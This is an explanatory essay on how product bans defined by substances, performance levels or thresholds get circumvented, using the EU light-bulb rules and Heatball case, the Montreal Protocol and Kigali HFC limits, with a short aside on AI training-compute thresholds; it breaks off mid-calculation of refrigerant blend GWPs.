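# How developers can get round bans defined by substances or capability thresholds

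## What a ban names, and the main ways round it

Legislators adopt bans to prevent harm, but an inspector can rarely look for the harm itself in a shop or factory. The ban therefore has to name a target that is easier to find, such as a chemical, a type of product or a score on a test. The target usually overlaps with the harm but almost never matches it exactly, so a manufacturer can obey the text and still do the damage, or breach it without doing any.

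The European Union's light bulb ban has a gap of this kind. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 244/2009* (2009) describes the harm in its preamble. The lamps used about 112 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2007, which produced 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the Commission expected them to use 135 terawatt-hours by 2020 if it did nothing. But nobody can check that total by looking at a product in a shop, so the regulation forbids putting on the market a "non-directional household lamp" that draws more watts than a formula allows for the light it gives. Most of the words in that phrase are open to argument, and some sellers have argued about them.

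### Kinds of target

A ban on wasteful bulbs could use any of seven kinds of target. The simplest is a named substance. An ordinary bulb makes light by heating a thin tungsten wire, the filament, until it glows, so the ban could forbid tungsten filaments. Inspectors could easily check for them, but manufacturers could go back to the carbon filaments used in early bulbs, which waste even more electricity.

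Legislators can instead ban a family, meaning everything that shares some feature. The Commission's definitions include one such family, the "filament lamp", which is any lamp whose light comes from a threadlike conductor heated by an electric current until it glows. This covers tungsten and carbon filament bulbs, including halogen bulbs, which are tungsten bulbs with a different gas inside. The drawback is that a family ban would outlaw an efficient filament bulb if somebody invented one, while still allowing wasteful lamps of other designs.

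A measured property is a physical quantity that anyone with the right instrument can measure in any object, such as its weight, its mercury content or the share of its electricity that it gives off as heat. A limit on that share would severely restrict ordinary light bulbs, but it would also outlaw toasters. Ordinary bulbs turn only about five percent of their energy into light, according to *Hoarding light bulbs is nonsense*, a press release from Germany's consumer federation (vzbv) and Federal Environment Agency.

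A performance level avoids the toaster problem because it rates how well a thing does a particular job, and so the text must say which job. American law works this way. Under the Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2022), nobody may sell a general service lamp that gives less than 45 lumens per watt (the lumen is a unit of visible light). The European formula is fussier. For a clear bulb giving Φ lumens, the maximum power in watts during most of the phase-in was

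P = 0.8 × (0.88√Φ + 0.049Φ)

with looser limits for dimmer bulbs in the early years. A clear bulb of 919 lumens could therefore draw about 57 watts, where an ordinary one draws 75. The formula mentions no technology, so a filament bulb that met the number could stay on sale.

When the quantity that matters is hard to measure, legislators sometimes limit an input that is easier to measure and use it as a proxy. For bulbs, the obvious input is wattage. *Bright and warm* (Sinico, 2010), a report for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, described the European measure as a ban on bulbs "brighter than 60 watts". This confuses the proxy with the quantity it stands for, because watts measure the electricity a bulb uses rather than the light it gives. A flat cap of 60 watts would permit a 60-watt bulb that gave hardly any light and forbid an efficient 100-watt floodlight.

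A ban on a capability applies to anything that a competent person could use or modify to do a certain thing, whatever its maker intended. Here that might mean any device that can light a room while wasting most of its power. Such a ban would be hard to get round through design or labelling, but it would also cover terrarium lamps and oven lights, and somebody would have to decide how ingenious the tester should be.

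Finally, a ban can name a purpose, so that a product's legality depends on what its maker or user intends it for. The Commission used purpose to decide which products its formula covered. It defined a lamp as "a source made in order to produce an optical radiation", and a household lamp as one intended for lighting a room at home. The regulation therefore sets a performance level for products that are defined by purpose. A seller whose product cannot meet that level can still try to place it outside the definition.

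### Circumvention, violation and wanted substitution

Circumvention means producing the result that a ban was supposed to prevent without breaching its text. An importer who smuggles in 100-watt bulbs when the text forbids importing them is committing a violation instead. Circumvention doesn't depend on motive, so a manufacturer who has never thought about carbon emissions can circumvent a climate rule by accident.

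Both differ from the substitution that a regulator hopes for, which is replacing the banned thing with a legal one that does the same job. Many bans are meant to bring this about. A household that swaps a filament bulb for an LED, a semiconductor light that uses far less electricity, has done what the Commission wanted. To judge whether a ban has worked, it is therefore not enough to know that a legal replacement exists. We also need to know whether the replacement keeps the harmful property, loses it, or brings a new harm.

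LEDs eliminate the ordinary bulb's waste of electricity, while carbon filament bulbs keep it and halogen bulbs keep most of it. The compact fluorescent lamp, the main alternative in 2009, is harder to classify. It uses a quarter to a third of the power of an ordinary bulb, but it contains mercury, and the Commission presumed that 80 percent of such lamps were not recycled. Power stations also emit mercury, however, and the Commission expected total mercury emissions to fall because the lamps needed less electricity. If that forecast was right, the new harm was real but smaller than the saving. A replacement that does serious harm, of the same kind or another, is usually called a regrettable substitution. For example, manufacturers replaced ozone-depleting chemicals with gases that strongly warm the climate.

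### Six ways round a definition

Most methods of circumvention fall under one of six headings.

- Substitution: a school bans cola, and the pupils bring energy drinks.
- Stopping just under the number: a courier refuses parcels over 20 kilograms, and the sender packs 19.9.
- Splitting one thing into several: a pharmacy sells each customer two packets of painkillers at most, and the customer walks on to the next pharmacy.
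- Changing the measured result: a boxer sweats off two kilograms before the weigh-in and drinks them back afterwards.
- Relabelling the purpose: a child who may use the computer only for homework explains that the game is research.
- Moving the work to someone not covered: a company forbids its staff to accept gifts, and a supplier sends the gifts to their spouses.

The European lamp formula left room for several of these. In the first stage, from September 2009, clear bulbs of up to 950 lumens had a looser power limit. A bulb could draw 81 watts at 950 lumens but only 59 at 951. A manufacturer could have made an 80-watt bulb of 960 lumens legal by dimming it to 950 lumens, without reducing the power it used.

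Splitting the light among several bulbs also raised the total power allowed, because the square root in the formula gives dim bulbs more watts per lumen than bright ones. Once the temporary exceptions had lapsed, a single clear bulb of 1,000 lumens could draw about 61 watts, while four bulbs of 250 lumens each could draw about 84 in total. The extra allowance has an innocent reason, which is that small filament bulbs are inherently less efficient, but it also lets a chandelier maker use more power for the same amount of light.

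For the measured result, the Commission specified that testers measure a lamp's light after 100 hours of use. A lamp that faded quickly after that would perform better in the test than in later use at home. The Commission seems to have anticipated this, since it also defined a "lumen maintenance factor", the ratio of a lamp's light later in life to its light at 100 hours.

### The Heatball

The best-known attempt to get round the lamp regulation relied on relabelling. In 2010 Siegfried Rotthäuser, a mechanical engineer from Essen, and his brother-in-law began importing 75- and 100-watt bulbs from China and selling them as "small heating devices" under the name Heatball. Sinico reported that they charged 1.69 euros each, sold the first 4,000 in three days and described the sale as "action art". They argued that a bulb that turns 95 percent of its electricity into heat is a poor lamp but an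 excellent heater. The figure was correct, and the environment agency used it to argue for getting rid of the bulbs.

On the Heatball website, the sellers quoted the Commission's definition of a lamp, a source "made in order to" produce light, and argued that theirs was made to produce heat and merely fitted the same socket. In a Heatball paper of November 2010, they argued that even if it was a lamp, it was a "special purpose lamp", a category outside the efficiency limits. The Commission had defined a special purpose lamp as one not intended for lighting a home because of its technical parameters or because the product information indicates that it is unsuitable. Meeting one condition was enough, but the sellers claimed to meet both. Their packaging carried the words "Do not use for illumination". On the technical side, a test institute had measured the 75-watt Heatball at 819 lumens, against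 919 for an ordinary 75-watt bulb.

The technical half of that argument is weak, and the Commission's formula counts against it. Cutting the light by 11 percent while drawing the same power makes an already inefficient lamp slightly less efficient, and the formula limited a clear bulb of 819 lumens to about 52 watts. The labelling half is much stronger, because the definition, read literally, let a printed warning take a bulb out of the efficiency rules.

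The authorities disagreed. Customs officers at Cologne-Bonn airport held a shipment of 40,000 Heatballs, and The Local, an English-language news site, reported that VDE, the German electrical engineering association, had examined the product and found that it fell under the lamp regulation. In December the district government ruled that the Heatball was a lamp. In a response that Save the Bulb (2010) published in rough translation, the sellers complained that the ruling was unexplained and asked why a bar-shaped electric patio heater was legal when a bulb-shaped one was not. They added that the Heatball had always been a protest and never a business model.

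The case then went to court. *Update on EU "Heatballs" avoiding Incandescent Ban* (2011), on the blog Freedom Light Bulb, reports that the sellers lost on 26 July 2011 because the Heatball was also a source of light. It adds that they tried Switzerland, outside the EU, and that the energy ministry there refused in October. The blog campaigned against the ban, so its account deserves some caution.

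Whether the Heatball keeps the harmful property depends on where and when its owner switches it on. The property is fully present in a ceiling fitting on a summer evening, but hardly present in a cold room that somebody would otherwise warm with an electric heater, where the buyer wants the heat. A customs officer at the airport can't see how the owner will use the Heatball, only that it fits a lamp socket and lights a room. If the blog has the court's reasoning right, German officials started from a definition by purpose and ended up applying something close to a test of capability.

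Rotthäuser and his brother-in-law deliberately drew attention to themselves. Other sellers used the special purpose category more quietly and did better. The Commission had foreseen the risk in 2009 and promised to check whether such lamps were ending up in general lighting. The National Measurement and Regulation Office's *NMRO investigation into special purpose lamps* (2014) describes the British market five years later. Its officers bought 44 special purpose lamps and found that the manufacturers were meeting their legal obligations. They also found that the lamps were easy to buy on the high street and online, and that some web shops described them in ways that could suggest they were suitable for the home. This looks like circumvention without violation, though the officers did not measure how many of the lamps were used in homes, and businesses told them that the market was shrinking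 as LEDs got cheaper.

The Commission tightened the definition in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/1428* (2015). A label was no longer enough. The lamp now needed technical parameters that ordinary lighting does not require, and an incandescent bulb longer than 60 millimetres could not qualify on shock resistance alone. Heating stayed on the list of special applications, but it was now followed by "infrared lamps" in brackets, and a 75-watt bulb emitting 819 lumens would be unlikely to count as one. The law still refers to purpose, however. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2020* (2019), which replaced the old rules, defines a light source as a product "intended to emit" light.

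American legislators dealt with the same weakness in a 2007 law that directed the Department of Energy to track sales of five exempt bulb types, including "rough service" bulbs, which are built to survive knocks. If sales of a type rose above twice the forecast, the department had to start work on a standard for it, and a statutory limit would apply if the department didn't finish in time. That limit took rough service and vibration service bulbs over 40 watts off the market from January 2018, according to an official notice reprinted in the trade publication tED Magazine. With this method, nobody has to decide what a bulb is really for, but regulators have to wait until many people have bought one.

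### Training, inference and FLOP

Limits on artificial intelligence use the same kinds of target, and the input that legislators most often choose as a proxy is computing power, or "compute". An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers, using example data or scored attempts at a task, until the model performs well. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. Both training and inference use compute.

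The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the amount of compute that a training run uses to the distance a car has travelled. The car's speed then corresponds to FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip works. A limit on chips may be set in FLOP/s, while a limit on training is set in total FLOP.

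The totals are very large, so people write them as powers of ten. The number 10²⁶, or 1e26 in computer notation, is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each step in the exponent multiplies by ten, so 10²⁵ is a tenth of 10²⁶. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations every second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶. Ten thousand such chips running together nonstop would take about 116 days.

Training compute measures what goes into making a model. It is a practical target because a developer can estimate it before training begins and others can verify it afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues treat it as a proxy for what a model can do and an imprecise proxy for how much harm the model could cause, partly because better algorithms may greatly reduce the compute needed to train an advanced model.

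## The ozone treaty: listed substances and the chemicals that replaced them

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known ban on named substances. Governments signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, a part of the stratosphere where ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Ozone loss lets more of that light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and other harms. Every UN member has ratified the treaty, and together they have almost eliminated the chemicals on its original list. They have also spent much of the time since 1987 dealing with the chemicals that manufacturers used instead.

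### How the list works

The treaty's limits apply to a chemical only if it appears in one of the annexes, however much ozone it destroys. The first annex listed eight chemicals. Five were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The other three were halons, which contain bromine and put out fires. Later amendments added more CFCs, the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, the pesticide methyl bromide, and the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) that had begun to replace CFCs.

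The treaty sets each government a single limit for each group of chemicals. To calculate a group's total, governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (ODP) and add the results. A chemical's ODP is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of it destroys, divided by the amount that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys.

weighted total = Σ (tonnes of chemical *i* × ODP of chemical *i*)

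CFC-12 has an ODP of 1, CFC-115 has 0.6 and halon-1301 has 10. A country with an allowance of 60 weighted tonnes of CFCs could therefore make 60 tonnes of CFC-12 or 100 tonnes of CFC-115. The limits apply to both production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't comply by closing its own factories and importing the same gas.

Under the 1987 text, industrialised countries only had to halve their CFCs by the end of the 1990s. At later meetings, the parties agreed to end production by 1996 in industrialised countries and by 2010 in developing ones, with a few exemptions.

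The weighting makes the treaty more flexible than a plain list, but it measures only damage to the ozone layer. A gas that destroys no ozone has a weight of zero, even if it causes other kinds of harm.

### From CFCs to HCFCs to HFCs

CFCs damage the ozone layer because they are so stable. CFC-12 has a lifetime of more than 100 years, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review that about 230 scientists prepared for the treaty's parties and that NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, hosts. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the molecule down, so air currents eventually carry it up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light there splits off its chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in a cycle. In its simplest form the cycle has two steps:

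Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Chemists could weaken this effect by adding hydrogen. HCFC-22 is CFC-12 with hydrogen in place of one of its two chlorine atoms. That halves the chlorine, but the hydrogen matters more because reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere can attack its bond. As a result, most HCFC-22 breaks down before reaching the stratosphere. Its ODP is 0.055, so a tonne of it destroys about as much ozone as 55 kilograms of CFC-11.

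Companies were already making HCFC-22 for air conditioners, which made it a convenient replacement. In 1990 the parties accepted HCFCs as "transitional substances" and asked only for data on them, and in 1992 they agreed to limit them. From 1996 an industrialised country's weighted HCFC consumption could not exceed its 1989 level plus a small percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, which the parties soon set at 2.8 percent. This allowance was generous because each tonne of HCFC-22 counted as only 0.055 tonnes. For each tonne of CFC-12 in the 1989 figures, a country could consume an extra 0.028 ÷ 0.055 tonnes of HCFC-22, or about half a tonne.

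The next step was to remove the chlorine altogether. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain only hydrogen, fluorine and carbon. Fluorine atoms that get loose in the stratosphere quickly bind to hydrogen and stay bound, so they don't keep destroying ozone as chlorine does. Some manufacturers moved from CFCs to HCFCs and then to HFCs. Others skipped HCFCs, including carmakers, who switched from CFC-12 to HFC-134a in the early 1990s.

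The table compares a common refrigerant from each generation. Global warming potential (GWP) is the warming that a kilogram of a gas causes over 100 years, relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The ODP and GWP figures come from the treaty's annexes.

| | CFC-12 | HCFC-22 | HFC-134a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | CCl₂F₂ | CHClF₂ | CH₂FCF₃ |
| Chlorine atoms | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ODP | 1 | 0.055 | 0 |
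| Approximate lifetime | over 100 years | 12 years | 14 years |
| GWP | 10,900 | 1,810 | 1,430 |
| Phase-out, industrialised countries | 1996 | 2020 | none |
| Phase-out, developing countries | 2010 | 2030 | none |

(The HCFC dates leave small allowances for servicing old equipment.)

The bottom half of the table complicates the case of HFCs, the standard example of regrettable substitution. Kilogram for kilogram, HFC-134a warms the climate about an eighth as much as the CFC-12 it replaced. NOAA's 2022 assessment estimates that cutting ozone-depleting substances will avoid 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world where their emissions had kept growing by 3 to 3.5 percent a year. So the switch to HFCs was good for the climate if the alternative was more CFCs, but it looks much worse compared with refrigerants that have hardly any warming effect, such as ammonia and some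 hydrocarbons, although those have drawbacks including toxicity and flammability. HFC use also kept growing, and by 2022 HFC emissions were causing about as much warming as the remaining emissions of CFCs and HCFCs combined.

The treaty placed no limit on HFCs until the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. By then, some national regulators had approved HFCs.

### The EPA's lists

In the United States, the regulator that approved HFCs later tried to withdraw its approval but couldn't. In *Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA* (2017), Judges Kavanaugh and Wilkins disagreed about whether it had the authority to do so.

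Congress put the protocol into American law in 1990 by amending the Clean Air Act. Section 612 required ozone-depleting substances to be replaced, as far as practicable, with alternatives that "reduce overall risks to human health and the environment". The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to publish lists of safe and prohibited substitutes for particular uses, and the law made it illegal to "replace" an ozone-depleting substance with a prohibited substitute. Anyone could petition the agency to add a chemical to either list or remove one. Overall risks to the environment presumably include climate change, so Congress seems to have foreseen regrettable substitution and given the EPA the job of preventing it.

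In 1994 the EPA listed certain HFCs as safe substitutes in products including aerosols, car air conditioners, commercial refrigerators and foams. It approved them for more products over the following decade, and many businesses adopted them. But in 1994 the agency also told people who had commented on its plans that section 612 did not authorise it to review substitutes for chemicals that did not themselves deplete ozone. It repeated this in 1996.

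The EPA changed its position on HFCs as concern about the climate grew. In 2009 it formally concluded that greenhouse gases may contribute to climate change, and so to deaths and extreme weather. In 2013 President Obama announced that the agency would use its substitutes programme against HFCs. A July 2015 rule then moved some HFCs from the safe list to the prohibited list for certain products. The rule applied even to manufacturers that had stopped using ozone-depleting substances long before.

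### *Mexichem* and the meaning of "replace"

Two makers of HFC-134a, Mexichem Fluor and Arkema, challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against government agencies. Their competitors Chemours and Honeywell, which had newer refrigerants to sell, supported the EPA, as did the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group.

Both sides agreed that HFCs do not deplete ozone, that the EPA could move a chemical between the safe and prohibited lists, and that it could forbid a manufacturer still using an ozone-depleting substance to switch to a prohibited HFC. By 2015, few, if any, such manufacturers were left. The dispute was over whether manufacturers that had switched to HFCs while they were on the safe list were still "replacing" anything.

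The EPA argued that a manufacturer replaces the old substance every time it uses the substitute. Kavanaugh, writing for himself and Judge Brown, thought this stretched the word "replace" too far. He wrote that President Obama replaced President Bush at noon on 20 January 2009, and did not replace him again each time he walked into the Oval Office. On the EPA's reading, a company would still be replacing CFCs a century from now. Kavanaugh also pointed out that the Senate had passed a version of the 1990 law that covered substances contributing to climate change, but negotiators from the two chambers had chosen the House's narrower text.

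Judge Wilkins dissented on this point. He noted that dictionaries also define "replace" as "to provide a substitute for", and that in this sense replacement can go on for years. People say that hybrid, electric and hydrogen cars are replacing the petrol engine, although no single car does so at a single moment. He also gave the example of a shopkeeper who swaps an old air conditioner containing a CFC for a new one that runs on an HFC. She is replacing a CFC that day, even if the manufacturer made the same switch twenty years earlier. The Senate bill would have phased out climate-warming chemicals directly and had no lists of substitutes, so its defeat revealed little about what Congress wanted done with the lists.

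Wilkins's most important objection was about incentives. Congress had forbidden only the substitutes on the prohibited list, so a manufacturer could legally adopt a chemical that the EPA had not yet fully evaluated. If replacement counts as a one-time event, a company that moves quickly can keep using the chemical it chose even after the agency finds it harmful.

In August 2017 the court ruled two to one that the EPA could not make companies replace HFCs, and it annulled the rule to that extent. But all three judges agreed that the agency had acted reasonably in taking HFCs off the safe list, and they approved its use of GWP scores to compare substitutes. As a result, the EPA could officially prohibit HFCs as substitutes, but nearly everybody who already used them could carry on. The majority left the agency free to argue instead that it could retroactively withdraw approval of a past replacement.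 To do so, the agency would have to find legal authority, explain its change of position and give companies fair warning.

Kavanaugh's reading is probably closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, though the shopkeeper example is a problem for it. On either reading, the trouble began with the drafting. Section 612 had a broad purpose, but its duty depended on there being an ozone-depleting substance to replace, so a manufacturer that obeyed the law also removed the EPA's basis for regulating it. A law requiring landlords to replace lead pipes with safe ones could fail in the same way. If the approved plastic turned out to be poisonous, the inspector could do nothing about houses where the lead had already gone. Congress could have avoided this by forbidding anyone to *use* a prohibited substitute in the listed products, whatever those products had contained before.

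### The sequels and the new statute

The EPA had issued a second rule in 2016 restricting HFCs in other equipment, including household refrigerators and large cooling systems. In April 2019 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of it for the same reason.

The agency, now under President Trump, had by then gone further than the court required. In 2018 it announced it would not apply the 2015 restrictions on HFCs to anyone, including companies that still used ozone-depleting substances. The NRDC and a group of states sued. In April 2020 the D.C. Circuit ruled for them, because the EPA had in effect changed a binding rule without first asking for public comment. The victory was small, because it restored the restrictions only for the few companies still using ozone-depleting substances.

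Congress settled the matter in December 2020, 26 years after the first approval, by passing the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act. The act names 18 HFCs and directs the EPA to cut their production and consumption to 15 percent of a baseline by 2036. It also lets the agency restrict their use in particular industries. The EPA's power no longer depends on what a product used to contain.

### Chlorine that nobody listed

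HFCs fell outside the ozone treaty's original limits because they don't harm ozone. Some chemicals that do harm it are still not on the list, such as dichloromethane (CH₂Cl₂), a solvent found in some paint strippers. It has as many chlorine atoms per molecule as CFC-12. Chemical companies also use it to make the refrigerant HFC-32.

The usual reason for leaving out such chemicals is that they don't last. NOAA's 2022 assessment describes "very short-lived substances", with lifetimes below about six months, that the protocol does not control. Most of each release breaks down in the lower atmosphere, and only a small fraction reaches the ozone layer. That fraction can still matter if releases grow. Between 2016 and 2020, chlorine in the lower atmosphere from controlled substances fell by about 15.4 parts per trillion a year, while chlorine from very short-lived gases, mostly of human origin,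 rose by about 2.1. The increase offset about a seventh of the decrease, at least at that altitude.

The effect on ozone so far is modest. The assessment estimates that dichloromethane emissions at their current level remove about one Dobson unit from the global average of around 300. A Dobson unit is equivalent to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick. The loss would reverse quickly if the emissions stopped, unlike the loss caused by CFCs. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reports that delegates to the treaty's meetings have worked on a draft decision about the need for more information on these substances.

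Producers of dichloromethane are therefore circumventing the treaty, though probably without meaning to.

### The feedstock exemption

A listed chemical is exempt from the treaty's limits when it is used as a feedstock, meaning a raw material that a factory converts into something else. The treaty's definition of "production" subtracts any amount "entirely used as feedstock in the manufacture of other chemicals". Many ozone-depleting substances have such uses. HCFC-22, for instance, is a starting material for the non-stick plastic PTFE, and carbon tetrachloride is one for some of the newest refrigerants. A tonne of carbon tetrachloride that the buyer turns into a refrigerant therefore counts as zero production, although the same tonne would count in full if the buyer used it as a solvent.

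The feedstock exemption adds a purpose test to a list of substances. It is easier to defend than the lamp rules that the Heatball sellers exploited, because a feedstock is consumed when a factory uses it properly. Its weak point is leakage. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the negotiators granted the exemption on the assumption that only 0.5 percent of the feedstock produced would escape into the air. They also expected feedstock production to decline.

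Neither assumption held. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary of the research, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, the scientists projected that emissions would average 3.6 percent of production between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changed, about seven times the original figure. They estimated that these higher emissions could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years.

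Earlier estimates were lower. In its 2022 assessment, NOAA calculated that eliminating feedstock emissions would bring chlorine and bromine at middle latitudes back to their 1980 levels almost four years sooner. That is still a long delay from an exemption that negotiators had treated as negligible. IISD reported that the parties considered a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed it.

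### The CFC-11 violation

In the 2010s somebody broke the treaty's rules outright by producing CFC-11, a gas once commonly used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. The deadline for ending its production had passed everywhere by 2010. Scientists expected emissions to continue, because old foam still leaks the gas, but to shrink.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 at remote measuring stations had fallen at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast after that. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or roughly 25 percent, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

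The same measurements gave clues about the source. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by about half, which pointed to emissions in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had also begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases, in a pattern that suggested the emissions came from eastern Asia. Faster demolition of old buildings could have released some extra CFC-11, but the scientists thought new production was more likely.

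In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma to narrow down where CFC-11 emissions were coming from. Stations on both islands had recorded pulses of polluted air, which the researchers traced back to their sources with weather models. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers openly admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11.

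Chinese authorities stepped up inspections, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level. NOAA's 2022 assessment attributes at least half of the unexpected emissions to the region the researchers identified. It adds that there are too few measuring stations, and too much uncertainty about leaks from old foam and equipment, to tell whether all of the unexpected emissions have stopped.

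In one respect, this violation was easier to deal with than the legal gaps, because a rise in atmospheric CFC-11 was strong evidence of cheating. The chemical has no significant natural source, and hardly anyone had a lawful reason to make more of it. By contrast, a rise in dichloromethane does not prove that anyone has broken the treaty. Detecting violations through air measurements requires monitoring stations close enough to the factories, and large regions have none. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, but failed to agree on a decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. They also failed to agree on measures that would have included action against illegal trade.

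### Whether the ozone layer is recovering

Despite these gaps, the treaty has mostly worked. The head of the Ozone Secretariat, Meg Seki, told the Kigali meeting that the parties had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. Levels of these substances in the stratosphere over Antarctica, where the annual ozone hole forms, peaked around 2000. They have since declined by about a third relative to levels before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The decline is slow because molecules released decades ago are still there.

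The scientists who advise the parties have published an executive summary of their next review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year. The last complete assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

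The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, averaging about 25 million square kilometres during the peak season (NOAA 2026). NOAA's scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 level.

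## The Kigali Amendment: a limit on warming effect

The Kigali Amendment brought HFCs under the ozone treaty even though they don't deplete ozone. Governments first proposed limiting HFCs this way in 2009, and delegates agreed on the final text in Kigali on 15 October 2016. By then HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing note *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The Secretariat attributes most of that growth to companies replacing CFCs and HCFCs, and the rest to people buying more cooling appliances.

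The amendment took effect at the start of 2019. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

### A list with weights

The amendment names its substances, as the original treaty did. A new Annex F lists 18 HFCs, and each government must keep its total consumption of them below a percentage of a baseline. The text of Article 2J, in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* (2016), expresses that total in "CO₂ equivalents", meaning the tonnes of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over 100 years:

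CO₂-equivalent total = Σ (tonnes of HFC *i* × GWP of HFC *i*)

A similar limit applies to production. The calculation weights each HFC by its global warming potential, just as the calculation for CFCs uses ozone-depleting potential. The weights run from 53 for HFC-152 to 14,800 for HFC-23.

A gas therefore counts against a country's allowance only if it is listed in the annex, and how much it counts depends on its GWP. If a chemist invented a new refrigerant with a GWP of 5,000, companies could sell it without using up any of their country's allowance until the parties added it to the annex.

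The parties agreed on four schedules.

| Countries | HFC baseline years | First limit | Later cuts below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034, 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040, 80% in 2045 |
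| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042, 85% in 2047 |

Each baseline also includes an allowance for HCFCs, because the negotiators expected some HCFC users to move to HFCs.

The developing countries' baseline years all fall after 2016, so their governments knew in advance which years would count. Every extra tonne of HFCs that a country consumed in those years raised its later allowances, and the most strongly warming HFCs raised them most. Governments could therefore change the measured result, as the boxer does before the weigh-in. It would be hard to prove that any country did so, because ordinary growth in air conditioning would look the same in the figures.

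So far the limits seem to be working. The Secretariat reports that almost all parties met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

The amendment's main benefit is the growth in HFC emissions it should prevent. NOAA's *How has the protection of climate by the Montreal Protocol expanded*, part of a 2022 explainer, puts HFC emissions in 2020 at about 1 gigatonne (a billion tonnes) of CO₂-equivalent. Without the amendment, they could have reached around 5 gigatonnes a year by 2050 and nearly double that by 2100. With full compliance, they should peak before 2040 at roughly 2 gigatonnes.

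Without the amendment, HFCs would cause 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. NOAA gives that whole range as the warming the amendment could avoid, but HFCs would still cause about 0.06 °C with it. The 5-gigatonne projection is an upper estimate that assumes no country would have restricted HFCs on its own. The Secretariat's figure for 2050 is a little lower, at 4.26 gigatonnes.

### Four refrigerants under two kinds of cap

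The Kigali Amendment limits the warming effect of HFCs rather than their weight, although a cap on weight would have been simpler. The choice matters a lot for some common refrigerants.

Companies often sell refrigerants as blends. The GWP of a blend is the average of its ingredients' GWPs, weighted by mass. NOAA lists R-404A, which many supermarket freezers use, as 52 percent HFC-143a, 44 percent HFC-125 and 4 percent HFC-134a. It lists R-410A, which is common in air conditioners, as half HFC-32 and half HFC-125.

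Published GWPs vary. For HFC-134a, NOAA gives 1,470 in its text and 1,360 in a figure, and 1,470 appears to be the more recent value. A table by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) lists 1,430 and 1,300, taken from two reports by the UN's climate science panel. The calculations below use 1,430, the value in Annex F (reproduced in Umweltbundesamt's *Montreal Protocol*), because governments have to use that annex to calculate their totals.

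R-404A: 0.52 × 4,470 + 0.44 × 3,500 + 0.04 × 1,430 ≈ 3,922

R-410A: 0.50 × 675 + 0.50 × 3,500 ≈ 2,088

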